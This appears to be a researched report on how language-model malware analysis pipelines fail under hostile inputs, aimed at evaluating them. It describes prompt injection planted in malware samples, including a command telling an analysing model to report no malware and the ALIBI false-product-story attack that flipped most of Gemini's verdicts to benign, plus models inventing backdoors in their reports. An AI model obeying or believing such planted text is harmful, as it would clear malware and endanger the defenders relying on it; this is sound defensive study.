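# Where language-model malware analysis fails under hostile inputs, and how to evaluate it

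## How language models are used to analyse malware

Malware is software that harms the owner of the machine it runs on, such as by stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or giving a stranger control of the computer. Malware analysis means finding out whether a suspicious file does such things, and how. Antivirus companies and corporate security teams have long done this with automatic scanners backed by a small number of specialists. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are a recent addition. In April 2023, Google's file-scanning service VirusTotal launched Code Insight, which explains in plain language what a submitted file does. VirusTotal (2023) warned at the launch that the model could make errors of judgement.

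Analysts call the file they are examining a sample, and they work on samples at two depths. Triage comes first and sorts samples into those to release, block or examine more closely; at high volume it has to take seconds. Full reverse engineering means working out how a finished program operates without its source code, and it can take a specialist hours per sample. Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025), in *Reversing at Scale*, put VirusTotal's intake at more than two million samples a day and say that even large operations fully reverse-engineered fewer than 1% of new files. Most of the systems below were built in the hope that a language model can give every file roughly the reading a junior analyst would.

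Malware analysis can be static or dynamic. Static analysis reads the file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records which files the program touches and which servers it contacts. Malware can check for signs of a sandbox and hide its harmful behaviour while it is in one. Fujii and Yamagishi (2024) note that static analysis is less exposed to this evasion, though it is slow and still mostly manual. Obfuscation and packing make static analysis harder. Obfuscation rewrites code so that it does the same thing but is hard to follow. Packing compresses or encrypts the real program inside a small loader, which restores it only at run time. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 48 papers, lists both as common countermeasures, along with anti-debugging (code that interferes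 with an analyst stepping through the program). It also lists weaknesses of the models, including invented findings, results that are hard to reproduce, and a limited ability to work out what machine code does.

### One program through a pipeline

InvoiceView.exe is an invented Windows program that displays invoices. It also copies the passwords saved in the user's browser and sends them to a remote server. Its author built it around a large open-source library for drawing documents, so it contains 9,000 functions (named blocks of code), 12 of which steal the passwords. An employee downloads it, and the company's security software passes it to an analysis pipeline, the whole system that takes in a sample and produces a decision.

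Most language models work on text, but an executable file is machine code, so other tools must first extract text from it. Some collect the strings (readable text inside the file), the imports (operating-system functions that the program declares it will use) and metadata such as the version number, company name and digital signature. A disassembler lists the processor instructions, while a decompiler reconstructs something close to source code. Quintero, Berry and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Malware Analysis with Gemini 1.5 Flash*, chose decompiled code for their Windows pipeline because it was 5 to 10 times more concise than disassembly. However, *Malsight* (2024) shows decompiled code that is longer and more tangled than the original source and lacks the function names that would tell a reader what each part is for.

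Whoever wrote InvoiceView.exe controls nearly all of this extracted evidence, including the strings, the company name and the amount of harmless code. The import list shows only the functions the program declares, and the program can load others while it runs. A valid signature is harder to fake because it requires the signer's private key. Packing matters most. Quintero and colleagues report that when the unpacking stage failed in the 2024 pipeline, the decompiler recovered only the packer's code, and Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly reported that the program's real purpose was not visible. They add that errors in the decompiled code carry through to the final report. Google has replaced that model several times since, but a newer one that reads the same decompiled text would still be missing the same information.

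The extraction tools belong to the defender, which makes their output look more trustworthy than it is. A reliable tool can accurately record a sentence that the malware author wrote. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore distinguishes which tool recorded a piece of evidence from who controls its contents. Provenance here means a record of both.

The next step is to select which code the model will see. Models read text as tokens, which are fragments usually a few characters long, and the context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. If each function of InvoiceView.exe decompiles to 300 tokens, the whole program comes to 2.7 million, and a window of one million leaves out at least 63% of it. The 12 functions that matter need only 3,600 tokens, so they fit easily if the selection rule picks them. The defender writes that rule, but the malware's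 author decides how much other material could be picked instead, and can guess what sort of code a rule is likely to favour. Coverage is the share of the relevant content that the model received and examined.

The pipeline then assembles the prompt. The defender writes a short opening that gives the task, the permitted verdicts (benign, suspicious, malicious, unknown) and the reply format. The evidence follows, so the malware author has supplied most of the prompt's text. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens. Delimiters and labels can mark where the evidence begins, but they do not stop it from influencing the model. Prompt injection exploits this with text in the data that the model treats as an instruction. Santos-Grueiro cites three reports by security firms of malicious code containing text aimed at AI-assisted analysis, so such attempts have been reported outside the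 laboratory.

The model replies with a verdict, usually accompanied by a confidence score and an explanation. For InvoiceView.exe, a good reply would be "malicious", 0.9, and a sentence about the browser's password store and the remote server. If the model writes out the 0.9 as generated text, it can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has compared such scores with outcomes. The explanation can also be right when the verdict is wrong. Quintero and colleagues describe a component of Hopper, a legitimate reverse-engineering program, that has persistent connections and command handlers. Code Insight described these features accurately but labelled the component malicious because it lacked the context in which that behaviour is normal.

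Sometimes the reply contains no analysis because a safety filter has blocked it. The filter, which is either trained into the model or run alongside it by the provider, stops requests or answers that resemble help with an attack. Code that steals passwords can trigger it regardless of who is asking or why. The malware's author has no access to the filter but supplies the material it reacts to.

A separate program, the output parser, reads the model's reply and copies the verdict into a database field. If the reply is cut off or ignores the requested format, the parser finds no usable verdict. Any run without a usable verdict is a non-answer, whether the cause was a refusal, a timeout, an aborted session or malformed output. The defender controls the parser, but if the model's explanation quotes the sample, the malware author's text can pass through the parser and appear on an analyst's screen.

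Finally, routing rules turn the model's verdict into an action. The pipeline releases a file if the verdict is a confident "benign", blocks it if the verdict is a confident "malicious", and sends the rest to an analyst. If the model gives no usable answer, a fail-open pipeline treats the file as clean, while a fail-closed one holds it for another check. The malware author cannot edit these rules, but can get a file through a fail-open pipeline by breaking the analysis, without having to fool the model.

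Scoring these decisions takes four terms. If the pipeline calls InvoiceView.exe malicious, that is a true positive; if it calls it benign, a false negative. A harmless invoice viewer gives a true negative when the pipeline clears it and a false positive when the pipeline flags it. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the pipeline flagged:

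precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 incoming files are malicious, and the pipeline flags 90 files, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 80/90, or 0.89. Recall is 80/100, or 0.80, because the pipeline missed 20 malicious files. The same pipeline would have lower precision on a stream with less malware.

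### Three designs

Code Insight is the best-documented deployed example of the pipeline above, which calls the model once. Quintero and colleagues report that in 2023 it handled only PowerShell scripts (a Windows scripting language) under 25 KB, then took in larger files and more formats as the context window of Google's Gemini models grew. Support for compiled programs came later. For Apple's executable format, the October 2025 version extracts entry points, the main imports and exports, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions, fits them into a window of one million tokens, and produces its report from a single call whatever the size of the file. The advantage of this design is speed. In the 2024 pipeline for Windows files, Quintero and colleagues measured an average of 12.72 seconds per file for the model stage over 1,000 samples, excluding unpacking and decompilation. The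 drawback is that the model cannot retrieve anything the selection step dropped.

File analysis in Microsoft Defender, a security product, gives a similar report to a human reader. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot produces an overview with an assessment and lists the file's strings, certificates and calls to operating-system functions. Microsoft says users should always review the result. The documentation gives little detail about how the report is produced, so assigning the system to one design would be a guess.

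A second design splits the material into chunks, has the model summarise or judge each one, and combines the answers. The documented deployment of this design analyses source code, not compiled programs. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes BewAIre, a system that checks proposed code changes at the software company Datadog, which sees nearly 10,000 of them a week. BewAIre splits a large change at file boundaries where it can and at line breaks otherwise. The model judges each chunk, and the system applies the most severe verdict to the whole change and alerts security engineers. The number of model calls grows quickly as the splitting goes deeper, so the system limits both the depth and the number of chunks.

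Chunking would give the 12 functions of InvoiceView.exe a better chance of reaching the model. But it could also separate the code that reads the passwords and the code that sends them into different chunks, and neither chunk might look like theft by itself. The combining rule can also cause false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and the errors are independent, a harmless program cut into 50 chunks has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, which is enough to flag the whole program under the most-severe-wins rule. A less strict rule, such as a majority vote, would miss the single malicious chunk that the design is meant to find. VirusTotal (2025) describes a version in which an analyst sends Code Insight one function at a time from a reverse-engineering tool, and each query includes the earlier answers with the analyst's corrections.

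An agent is a model that chooses its own next step. Cisco Talos' *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick* explains that software gives the model a set of tools, with a description of each, and the model chooses which to use at each step. The software runs each request and adds the output to the model's context. When analysing InvoiceView.exe, an agent might read the imports, request the decompiled code of every function that opens a network connection, trace one of them back to the password store, and then stop.

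Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that analyses files in stages. Automatic tools first identify the file type and the areas of interest, then reconstruct the control-flow graph, a map of the paths that execution can take through the program. The model then examines functions one after another, calling decompilers and other tools, and adds each result to a "chain of evidence" that a person can audit. A validator checks the claims in the draft report against that chain and against statements from human experts. In one test, the draft claimed that a function was there to hinder debugging; the validator marked the claim as unsupported, and it was wrong. Microsoft reports high precision in tests, with recall that fell sharply on harder files, and says that one of Ire's cases was strong enough to justify automatic blocking. Microsoft's undated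 *Project Ire* page says that the system "will ship" inside Defender under the name Binary Analyzer, but this does not show that it has been deployed.

Google Threat Intelligence's *Agentic Platform* describes a Malware Analyst Agent that runs on Gemini 3. Google announced general availability of the platform that contains it in Google Threat Intelligence's *February 2nd, 2026* release note. If a file is not in VirusTotal's public collection, the agent runs it in a private sandbox and writes its report from the results. Users can inspect every tool call. The documentation limits reverse engineering to small Linux programs, and to Android apps under 5 MB without heavy obfuscation, which take the agent 5 to 10 minutes. Google advises users to double-check critical information.

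An agent gives a malware author more openings than a single model call does, because each tool result brings in new text from the sample, and that text can affect which tool the model calls next. A bad call wastes time if the tools can only read, but it can do damage if they can run files, change settings or contact servers. If the agent stores notes, a false statement taken from a sample could also remain after the prompt in which it first appeared. Google's agent, for example, gained a persistent file system in May 2026, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *May 25th, 2026* note.

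Real systems mix these designs. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes the 2026 version of BewAIre, which runs a cheap model over chunks of the input and calls an agent only if that model finds something suspicious. Large software packages sometimes overflowed the agent's context, and the system then cut the material or fell back on the first model's verdict. The team preferred to solve this by giving the agent a map of the files and a tool for reading parts of them on demand. Human researchers check the flagged packages that come from public registries.

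### What the defender sees when a pipeline fails

Planted text, very large inputs and alarming content can each cause several kinds of failure. A prompt injection, for example, might produce a wrong verdict in one pipeline and a dangerous tool request in another. The table therefore sorts failures by what reaches the defender, not by cause.

| Failure | What happened | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|
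| Misclassification | The analysis finished with the wrong verdict | An ordinary report with a verdict and a fluent explanation; no error message |
| Truncation | The pipeline analysed only part of the sample | Often the same ordinary report; the missing part shows up only if the pipeline logs its coverage |
| Refusal | The model or its provider declined the task on safety grounds | A refusal message, an error or an empty verdict field; in a fail-open pipeline, possibly just a file marked clean |
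| Unsafe tool use | The agent requested or took an action that the analyst had not authorised | An unexpected entry in the tool log, sometimes beside a correct verdict |

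## Misclassification before anyone targets the model

A pipeline can return a fluent report and still misclassify a sample whose author wasn't trying to fool a language model. This error rate is the baseline for judging any attack. If a pipeline already misses a quarter of ordinary malware, a file designed to fool the model might have gone undetected anyway. Packed and obfuscated malware counts as ordinary here, since malware authors used both techniques against human analysts and antivirus scanners long before language models arrived.

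Clearing InvoiceView.exe, the invented password stealer, would be a false negative, or missed malware. Flagging a genuine invoice viewer would be a false positive, or false alarm, and could block software that the company's staff need. A correct verdict can also come with wrong details. If the report describes InvoiceView.exe as ransomware, or puts it in the wrong family (a group of samples that share code and usually an author), the response team looks for encrypted files when it should be resetting passwords. A correct verdict can also rest on a made-up reason, such as "malicious, because it disables the antivirus" when the program does no such thing. That verdict still counts as a success in an accuracy score, but an analyst who checks the reason and finds no such behavior may release the file.

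Most studies score only the malicious-or-benign label, so they measure missed malware and false alarms but reveal little about how often models name the wrong malware family or invent reasons. The 2026 survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* covers only two papers on malware analysis by agents, and only one of them deals with families or behaviour. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (Chawla and Prasad, 2026) gives a secondhand figure for wrongly identified capabilities, from a 2024 study by Pordanesh and Tan. In that study GPT-4, now several generations old, had a 46.7% error rate when identifying stealth techniques.

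### Project Ire on drivers and on hard files

In August 2025, Microsoft published the results of testing Project Ire, its prototype analysis agent, on a tidy public dataset and on a real backlog. The false-positive rate below is the share of harmless files that Ire flagged.

| Test | Files | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | Known malicious drivers, and benign ones from Windows Update | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
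| Hard files | Nearly 4,000 files awaiting manual review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious ones came from Living off the Land Drivers, a public database of drivers that attackers use to get past security controls. Ire classified 90% of all the drivers correctly. The hard files were waiting for an expert after Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify them.

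A recall of 0.26 means that Ire missed about three in four of the malicious hard files. The published rates also imply how many there were. If a share p of the files is malicious, then

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

and the hard-file figures give a p of about 0.55. On 4,000 files that works out at roughly 2,200 malicious ones, of which Ire found about 580 and missed about 1,640, with about 70 false alarms. The high precision depends heavily on this mix. On a stream where 1% of files are malicious, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 6%, or 15 false alarms for each real detection. An ordinary stream would contain many easier files than this backlog, so 6% is no forecast, but neither is 0.89.

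Several things probably lowered recall. The backlog held only files that other tools had failed on, so files with a familiar signature or an obvious giveaway had already been removed. Microsoft also says these files were newer than the language models' training data. It makes no such claim for the drivers, and since the malicious drivers came from a public database, a model could have read about some of them in training. The two groups of drivers came from different places, so differences unrelated to harmful behaviour, such as who made the driver, could have helped a model separate them. Microsoft did not test these explanations separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

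Recall fell sharply between the two tests, while the false-positive rate rose only from 2% to 4%. One would expect this from a system that labels a file malicious when it finds evidence of malice and benign when it finds none. Ire's final report classifies each file as malicious or benign, with no option for "not enough evidence".

No later measurements of Ire appear to be public. Microsoft did not name the language models it used, so it is hard to guess how a newer model would change these results.

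### One call on decompiled code

Ire can keep calling tools until it has enough evidence. Chawla and Prasad tested a much simpler pipeline. They used Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool, to decompile each Windows program into C code, then asked the model in a single prompt whether the file was malware. The model could answer only true or false.

The first test used programs from 2017, and all the malicious ones were backdoors (programs that give an attacker hidden access). Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the language models, catching 264 of 355 malicious files (74%) and wrongly flagging 52 of 364 benign ones (14%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet also caught 74% but wrongly flagged 47%. Llama 3.3 70B caught 85% but flagged 79% of the benign files, which makes it nearly useless as a filter. The comparison is rough because files too long for a model were excluded, so each model was tested on a somewhat different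 set. A conventional machine-learning classifier, trained on file features from the same collection, reached 98.5% accuracy. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in this test.

Chawla and Prasad then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on labelled files from the 2017 collection, using only the 100 smallest malicious and 100 smallest benign files to save tokens and money. They tested it on files from 2025. These included 120 malicious samples from 49 families, taken from the public repository MalwareBazaar, and 28 benign drivers and low-level utilities, chosen because such programs do many of the same things as malware. Splitting the data by date is sound here because newly submitted malware from 2025 could not have been in the tuning set.

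Fine-tuning raised the number of malicious files caught from 71 to 101 of 120, or from 59% to 84%. False alarms rose from 4 to 6 of the 28 benign files. The tuned model's false-positive rate was therefore 21%, but with so few benign files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Its precision of 94.4% is high in large part because 81% of the test files were malicious. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.0%, slightly below the 89.6% that a program would get by flagging every file in this test.

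Chawla and Prasad also report that the tuned model beat the conventional classifier on the 2025 files, but whether it did depends on which of two conflicting tables is right. One table gives the classifier 4 false alarms and 24 correct clearances on the 28 harmless files, which would make it better than the tuned model on both detection and false alarms. The percentages in the other table match only if those two numbers are swapped, giving 24 false alarms. Chawla and Prasad also conclude that even the tuned model gets worse on newer malware, but this is hard to check because they report no test of that model on held-out files from 2017. The untuned model did get worse, catching 74% of the 2017 malware and 59% of the 2025 malware.

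### Why identical behaviour can read differently

A sample may look unlike the code a model learned from because it differs in age or because someone deliberately rewrote it. A language model has only the text of the code, and it infers behaviour largely from learned patterns, such as a familiar function name or the usual order of steps in a file transfer. Rewriting can break those patterns without changing what the program does, so the new version works just as well for the person running it. The model must then follow the code step by step to work out what it does, which is harder than recognising a familiar pattern.

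Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, tested this with obfuscation that a compiler applies automatically as it builds a program. They used four transformations:

- Control-flow flattening replaces the program's normal branches and loops with one central loop that chooses which piece to run next.
- Bogus control flow adds branches that never run.
- Instruction substitution swaps a simple operation for a longer equivalent.
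- Basic-block splitting cuts straight runs of instructions into shorter pieces and joins them with jumps.

The test material was 40 C functions from a dataset called Devign, 20 vulnerable and 20 secure. A vulnerable function contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, which is different from being malware. Despite the paper's subtitle, then, the experiment shows how rewriting affects a model's reading of code and bears on malware detection only indirectly. The obfuscated code reached the models as text in the compiler's intermediate language, halfway between source code and machine code. Böke and Torka asked each question three times and took the majority answer. Converted from rates to counts, the results are:

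| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, before and after (of 20) | Secure functions wrongly flagged, before and after (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17, then 16 | 5, then 15 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 15, then 16 | 8, then 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14, then 18 | 8, then 14 |

After obfuscation, false alarms rose for all three models, while misses barely changed for GPT-4o and Gemini and fell for Claude. GPT-4o flagged 22 of the 40 functions before obfuscation and 31 after it, and its accuracy dropped from 80% to 52.5%, close to guessing. Böke and Torka's counts contradict their claim that obfuscation makes models pass vulnerable functions as benign.

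With 20 functions in each group, a change of one or two means nothing, but a jump from 5 to 15 is unlikely to be chance. The published results do not separate the four transformations. The models also received the original C source before the compiler's version, which may have helped them. Newer models have replaced all three. For a malware pipeline, the practical worry is that a model that treats strange-looking code as a sign of harm will also flag legitimate commercial programs that companies have obfuscated to protect their code.

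Removing names is a cleaner test, because function and variable names normally don't affect what a compiled program does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, a benchmark of 262 compiled versions of 19 private programs, which average about 17,000 lines of code. Each version has six tasks that an agent can complete only by working out what the program does. Some of the paper's authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they tested. Removing the names lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71%. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 fell by 10% to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra's did not fall. Dependence on names therefore looks like a weakness that better models can avoid.

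### Invented backdoors and flagged clean programs

Neither Chawla and Prasad nor Böke and Torka scored the reasons behind a verdict. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) came closer with the BinaryAudit benchmark, in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They hid backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled them and gave agents Ghidra and similar tools. In most tasks, an agent passed only if it gave the address of the function containing the backdoor, so an agent that suspected the wrong part of the program failed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of the time, although Grabowski and colleagues thought a skilled human could spot the backdoors fairly easily.

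Opus 4.6 missed one backdoor even though all the evidence was available. It identified the planted function and the system commands it executed, but attributed them to a legitimate feature of the program and moved on without checking where the commands came from. They came from the network, which made the function a backdoor.

Gemini 3 Pro erred in the other direction. Its output described a disguised backdoor in one server that would execute whatever text a user supplied for one setting. The program actually checks that the setting is a number and never executes it. Several other details in the output appear nowhere in the source code. Had that server contained a real backdoor somewhere else, a yes-or-no test would have marked the answer correct.

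In a milder case, Project Ire correctly labelled as malicious a program that shuts down antivirus software, and had sound evidence, but its draft report also contained the false anti-debugging claim that its validator caught. Microsoft fixed the problem by updating the decompiler rules, which suggests that the mistake began in the extracted code.

A model can also get the right answer from memory. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT models on 88 public puzzles in which the solver must recover a hidden string from a compiled program. Some models could reproduce the hidden strings of one puzzle collection, picoCTF, from the descriptions alone. *Reveree* found little sign of this on the other collection, NYU-CTF, where the models still solved most of the same puzzles after they were renamed or reworded. A model could likewise recognise a famous malware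 sample and write up an analysis that it never carried out.

Most of the models in BinaryAudit had trouble with clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues found that models reported nonexistent backdoors or other problems in them 28% of the time. They say practical malware detection needs a false-positive rate below 0.001%, because most software is safe. On 100,000 clean files, a 28% rate would produce 28,000 false alarms, compared with one at 0.001%.

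Models vary widely around this average. Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, a results page for one clean program in the benchmark, lists 14 models. Eleven of them, including Gemini 3 Pro, never raised a false alarm on it. Claude Opus 4.5 cleared it in a third of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged it every time. A model can also score well on a clean program by never reporting backdoors in any program. GPT-5 always cleared this one, but Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's updated ranking, reports that it found only 2% of the planted backdoors.

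GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest reasoning setting had the best balance in that ranking, finding 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49%, with a false-positive rate of 17%. A model can therefore avoid false alarms on this benchmark and still detect a substantial share of backdoors. However, the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs, so the true false-positive rate could still be far above 0.001%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 clean files with no false alarms.

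### Would stronger models remove these errors?

Most of the models in these tests have successors, and there is good evidence that upgrading will fix errors about what a program can do. SRE-Bench includes four synthetic malware programs, and the agent has to undo their effects without damaging the user's own data, which it can hardly do without understanding the programs. An incomplete clean-up earns nothing. GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 out of 6 on these programs, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.06, and no other publicly available model in the test got above 0.45. The averages leave out runs that produced no gradable result. Astra had 81 of those across the 262 program versions, largely because it refused.

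The results showed a similarly large change when Spence and colleagues protected the same programs with packing, encryption and other defences against analysis. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 5.33 to 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50, while Astra's fell by 0.10.

Newer models do not always perform better. In the tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 62% of the puzzles, up from 52% for Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.4 solved 49%, down from 55% for the older GPT-5. On the harder puzzles, agents usually recovered the program's structure and then stalled when they had to understand what the code did. Allowing them more money, more rounds or more persistence led to success in only 10% to 15% of the failed runs. In Quesma's ranking, GPT-5.4 found 18% of the backdoors at its highest setting, well below the older GPT-5.2-Codex. A team that upgrades its model therefore has to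 measure the error rates again.

Other errors start before the model reads anything, as when unpacking failed in Google's 2024 pipeline. Grabowski and colleagues had a similar problem with Caddy, a 50 MB web server written in Go. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load it and returned incorrect data, while IDA Pro, a commercial alternative, loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code. The researchers left Go programs out of BinaryAudit for this reason, so its scores do not include such failures.

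Whether a better model helps with missing evidence depends on the pipeline's design. If the model is called once on a fixed extract, an upgrade cannot restore what the tools dropped. An agent can try another tool, or run the program and inspect it after it has unpacked itself. Astra's scores on protected programs show that this can work, and it scored higher on Go than on any other language, although the SRE-Bench programs are much smaller than many real ones. However, Astra cost an average of $13.50 and took 18 minutes per program. For the two million samples VirusTotal receives each day, that would be $27 million. Only a small share of files could be analyzed this way, and the cheaper pipeline needed to choose them would miss some malware itself.

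The case for waiting is weakest on false alarms. SRE-Bench tests only whether a model can work out what a program does, not whether it can judge the program harmless, so the scores contain no false-positive rate for Astra or any other current model. Better code understanding may not be enough to lower that rate. Code Insight raised a false alarm on Hopper because it lacked context, even though it had read the code correctly. Likewise, a remote-control program can be a support tool on one computer and spyware on another, depending on who installed it and why. If the pipeline does not supply that information, the model has to guess.

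Even the strongest model also gives different answers on different runs. In an internal test without safety restrictions or a spending limit, Astra made four attempts at each of the 262 program versions. It solved 99.2% of them at least once, but 126 of the 1,048 attempts did not get full marks, and 69 versions had both successful and unsuccessful attempts. The benchmark's private grader identified the correct attempts, but malware analysts have no equivalent. Microsoft points out that no program can automatically check a malware verdict and that the final test is expert review.

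## Misclassification caused by text planted in the sample

Programs contain a lot of text that has no effect when they run, such as comments in a script or the product description in a Windows executable. Because this text ends up in the prompt, whoever wrote the password stealer InvoiceView.exe can use it to write to the model. Planted text can cause a wrong verdict in two ways.

The planted text may be a command, such as an order to stop the analysis and report a clean file. A model that complies has abandoned the defender's task and may never have examined the program. The text may instead be a false explanation, such as a description of InvoiceView.exe as part of a password manager. A model that accepts the explanation continues the defender's task and detects that the program reads saved passwords, but treats this as normal for a password manager. This report uses "obeys" for the first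 case and "believes" for the second, but both words describe only how the text changes the model's output.

Developers defend against planted commands by training models to ignore instructions inside data and by marking where the data begins. Even if these measures block every command, they don't stop false explanations, because the model is supposed to use the data. Product names and descriptions are usually true, and they often supply the kind of context that Code Insight lacked when it flagged Hopper. A pipeline that uses this context will raise fewer false alarms, but malware authors can exploit it by planting false names and descriptions.

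Agents that do other work have the same weakness. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) summarised research on "Agent Data Injection", in which false information that an agent trusts can cause it to decide wrongly or act harmfully without appearing compromised.

### Commands found in real malware

In June 2025 someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded an unfinished Windows program to VirusTotal. Its code contained a command for any language model reading it to forget its instructions and report no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the security company gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and that both continued the analysis without following the command. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, a shorter account of the case, the company's analysis system labelled the file malicious and reported the attempted injection.

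Newer models have replaced both o3 and GPT-4.1. The test also covered only one command, which Check Point Research thought was badly written, and the company claims only that this command fails against some models. A better command might have worked on the same two models.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, Cisco Talos, 2026) surveys a wider range of attempts. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, all containing text meant to influence automated analysis. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* reports that Google's researchers have also seen it in real use.

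Malware authors copy these texts from one another. In the 15 months after the first FRUITSHELL upload, Fetterman found its planted comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text to a named instructor of red teams, which test organisations by attacking them with permission. The text turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

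The survey's main figure for effectiveness is that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This figure is hard to use because the opening summary gives it without the models, the number of runs or a definition of a favourable outcome. A favourable outcome could be a benign verdict, a milder label or an analysis that stopped early, and these have very different consequences for a pipeline.

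The 35% is also a share of runs, not of samples. The techniques might have fooled the model on every run for about a third of the samples, or on about a third of the runs for every sample. Taking the majority verdict from three runs would help in the second case but not in the first. The 35% describes the best techniques, so the others fooled the model less often.

The figure also doesn't measure how often models follow commands. FRUITSHELL's comment contains both a message to the model that no analysis is needed and a false description of what the script does. Either could lead a model to clear the script. To distinguish their effects, researchers would need to plant each kind of text separately in copies of the same files.

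### Commands and a false story in the same files

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *ALIBI*, using 50 malicious Windows programs from the MalwareBazaar repository. They built a simple static pipeline that extracted each file's metadata, imports and readable strings, but no decompiled code. The model then returned a verdict (benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious), a confidence score and a short explanation in a single call.

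Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 unmodified files as malicious. Choi and colleagues continued with only those 35, which kept Gemini's ordinary misses out of the count. They then planted text in each file that falsely described it as a legitimate product and gave innocent explanations for its suspicious features. The planted text never runs, and the program's code and list of imports stayed the same.

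Gemini classified 30 of the 35 files as benign when they contained the false story, an attack success rate of 86% if success means changing a malicious verdict to a benign one. It classified none as benign when they contained planted commands instead. The benign verdicts usually had high confidence, so a pipeline that releases files with confident "benign" verdicts would have let through most of the files containing the false story.

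Choi and colleagues report in their introduction that none of the planted commands produced a benign verdict, but they include no table of results for the commands, so it is unclear how varied or well written these were. Better commands might have worked. Still, Gemini resisted some commands and was misled by a planted story, which is enough to show that resistance to commands does not guarantee resistance to stories. The result for commands also helps to rule out chance, because if Gemini's verdicts varied randomly between runs, some of the files with planted commands should have been classified as benign too.

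The size of the effect depended on the story. In an earlier round, Choi and colleagues tested three versions on Gemini, and these changed 14, 18 and 29 of the 35 verdicts to benign. A team that tested its pipeline with only the weakest version would have found less than half the effect of the strongest. Choi and colleagues then used the most effective version in the main test, on the same 35 files they had used to choose it. That could make the final result slightly too high, though a slight overestimate would not explain a gap between 30 and zero.

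With only 35 files, the true rate for similar malware could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 94%. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the modified programs still worked because they had left the executable parts unchanged. This is reasonable, but they did not run the programs to confirm it.

The missing decompiled code probably matters more. A model that reads FRUITSHELL's script can catch the lie, because nothing in the script does what the comment describes. The ALIBI story is harder to disprove because it gives an innocent reason for features the program really has. The code might still expose it, for example by showing where the program sends the data it collects. Nobody has published a test of the same story on a pipeline that supplies decompiled code or sandbox logs, so the 86% applies to pipelines that judge a file from its imports, strings and metadata.

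### Did the other two models resist?

Choi and colleagues gave the same modified files to GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and repeated the test on 40 malicious Linux programs with the story adapted to Linux. The table shows the verdicts after the story was added, calculated from the published percentages and average downgrades. The Linux rows assume that those percentages cover all 40 files.

| Files | Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious |
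|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Windows | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 35 Windows | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| 35 Windows | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 40 Linux | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| 40 Linux | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 39 |
| 40 Linux | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 37 |

GPT and Claude never made the most dangerous error in triage, which is calling a malicious file benign. But zero out of 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, so the result doesn't rule out the story sometimes getting a file past them. Where Claude kept its malicious verdict, its explanation described the story as suspicious and compared it with the program's imports.

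Newer models have replaced all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already in use by June 2025, was the oldest, so the gap may partly reflect progress between model generations rather than a lasting difference between companies. Choi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking.

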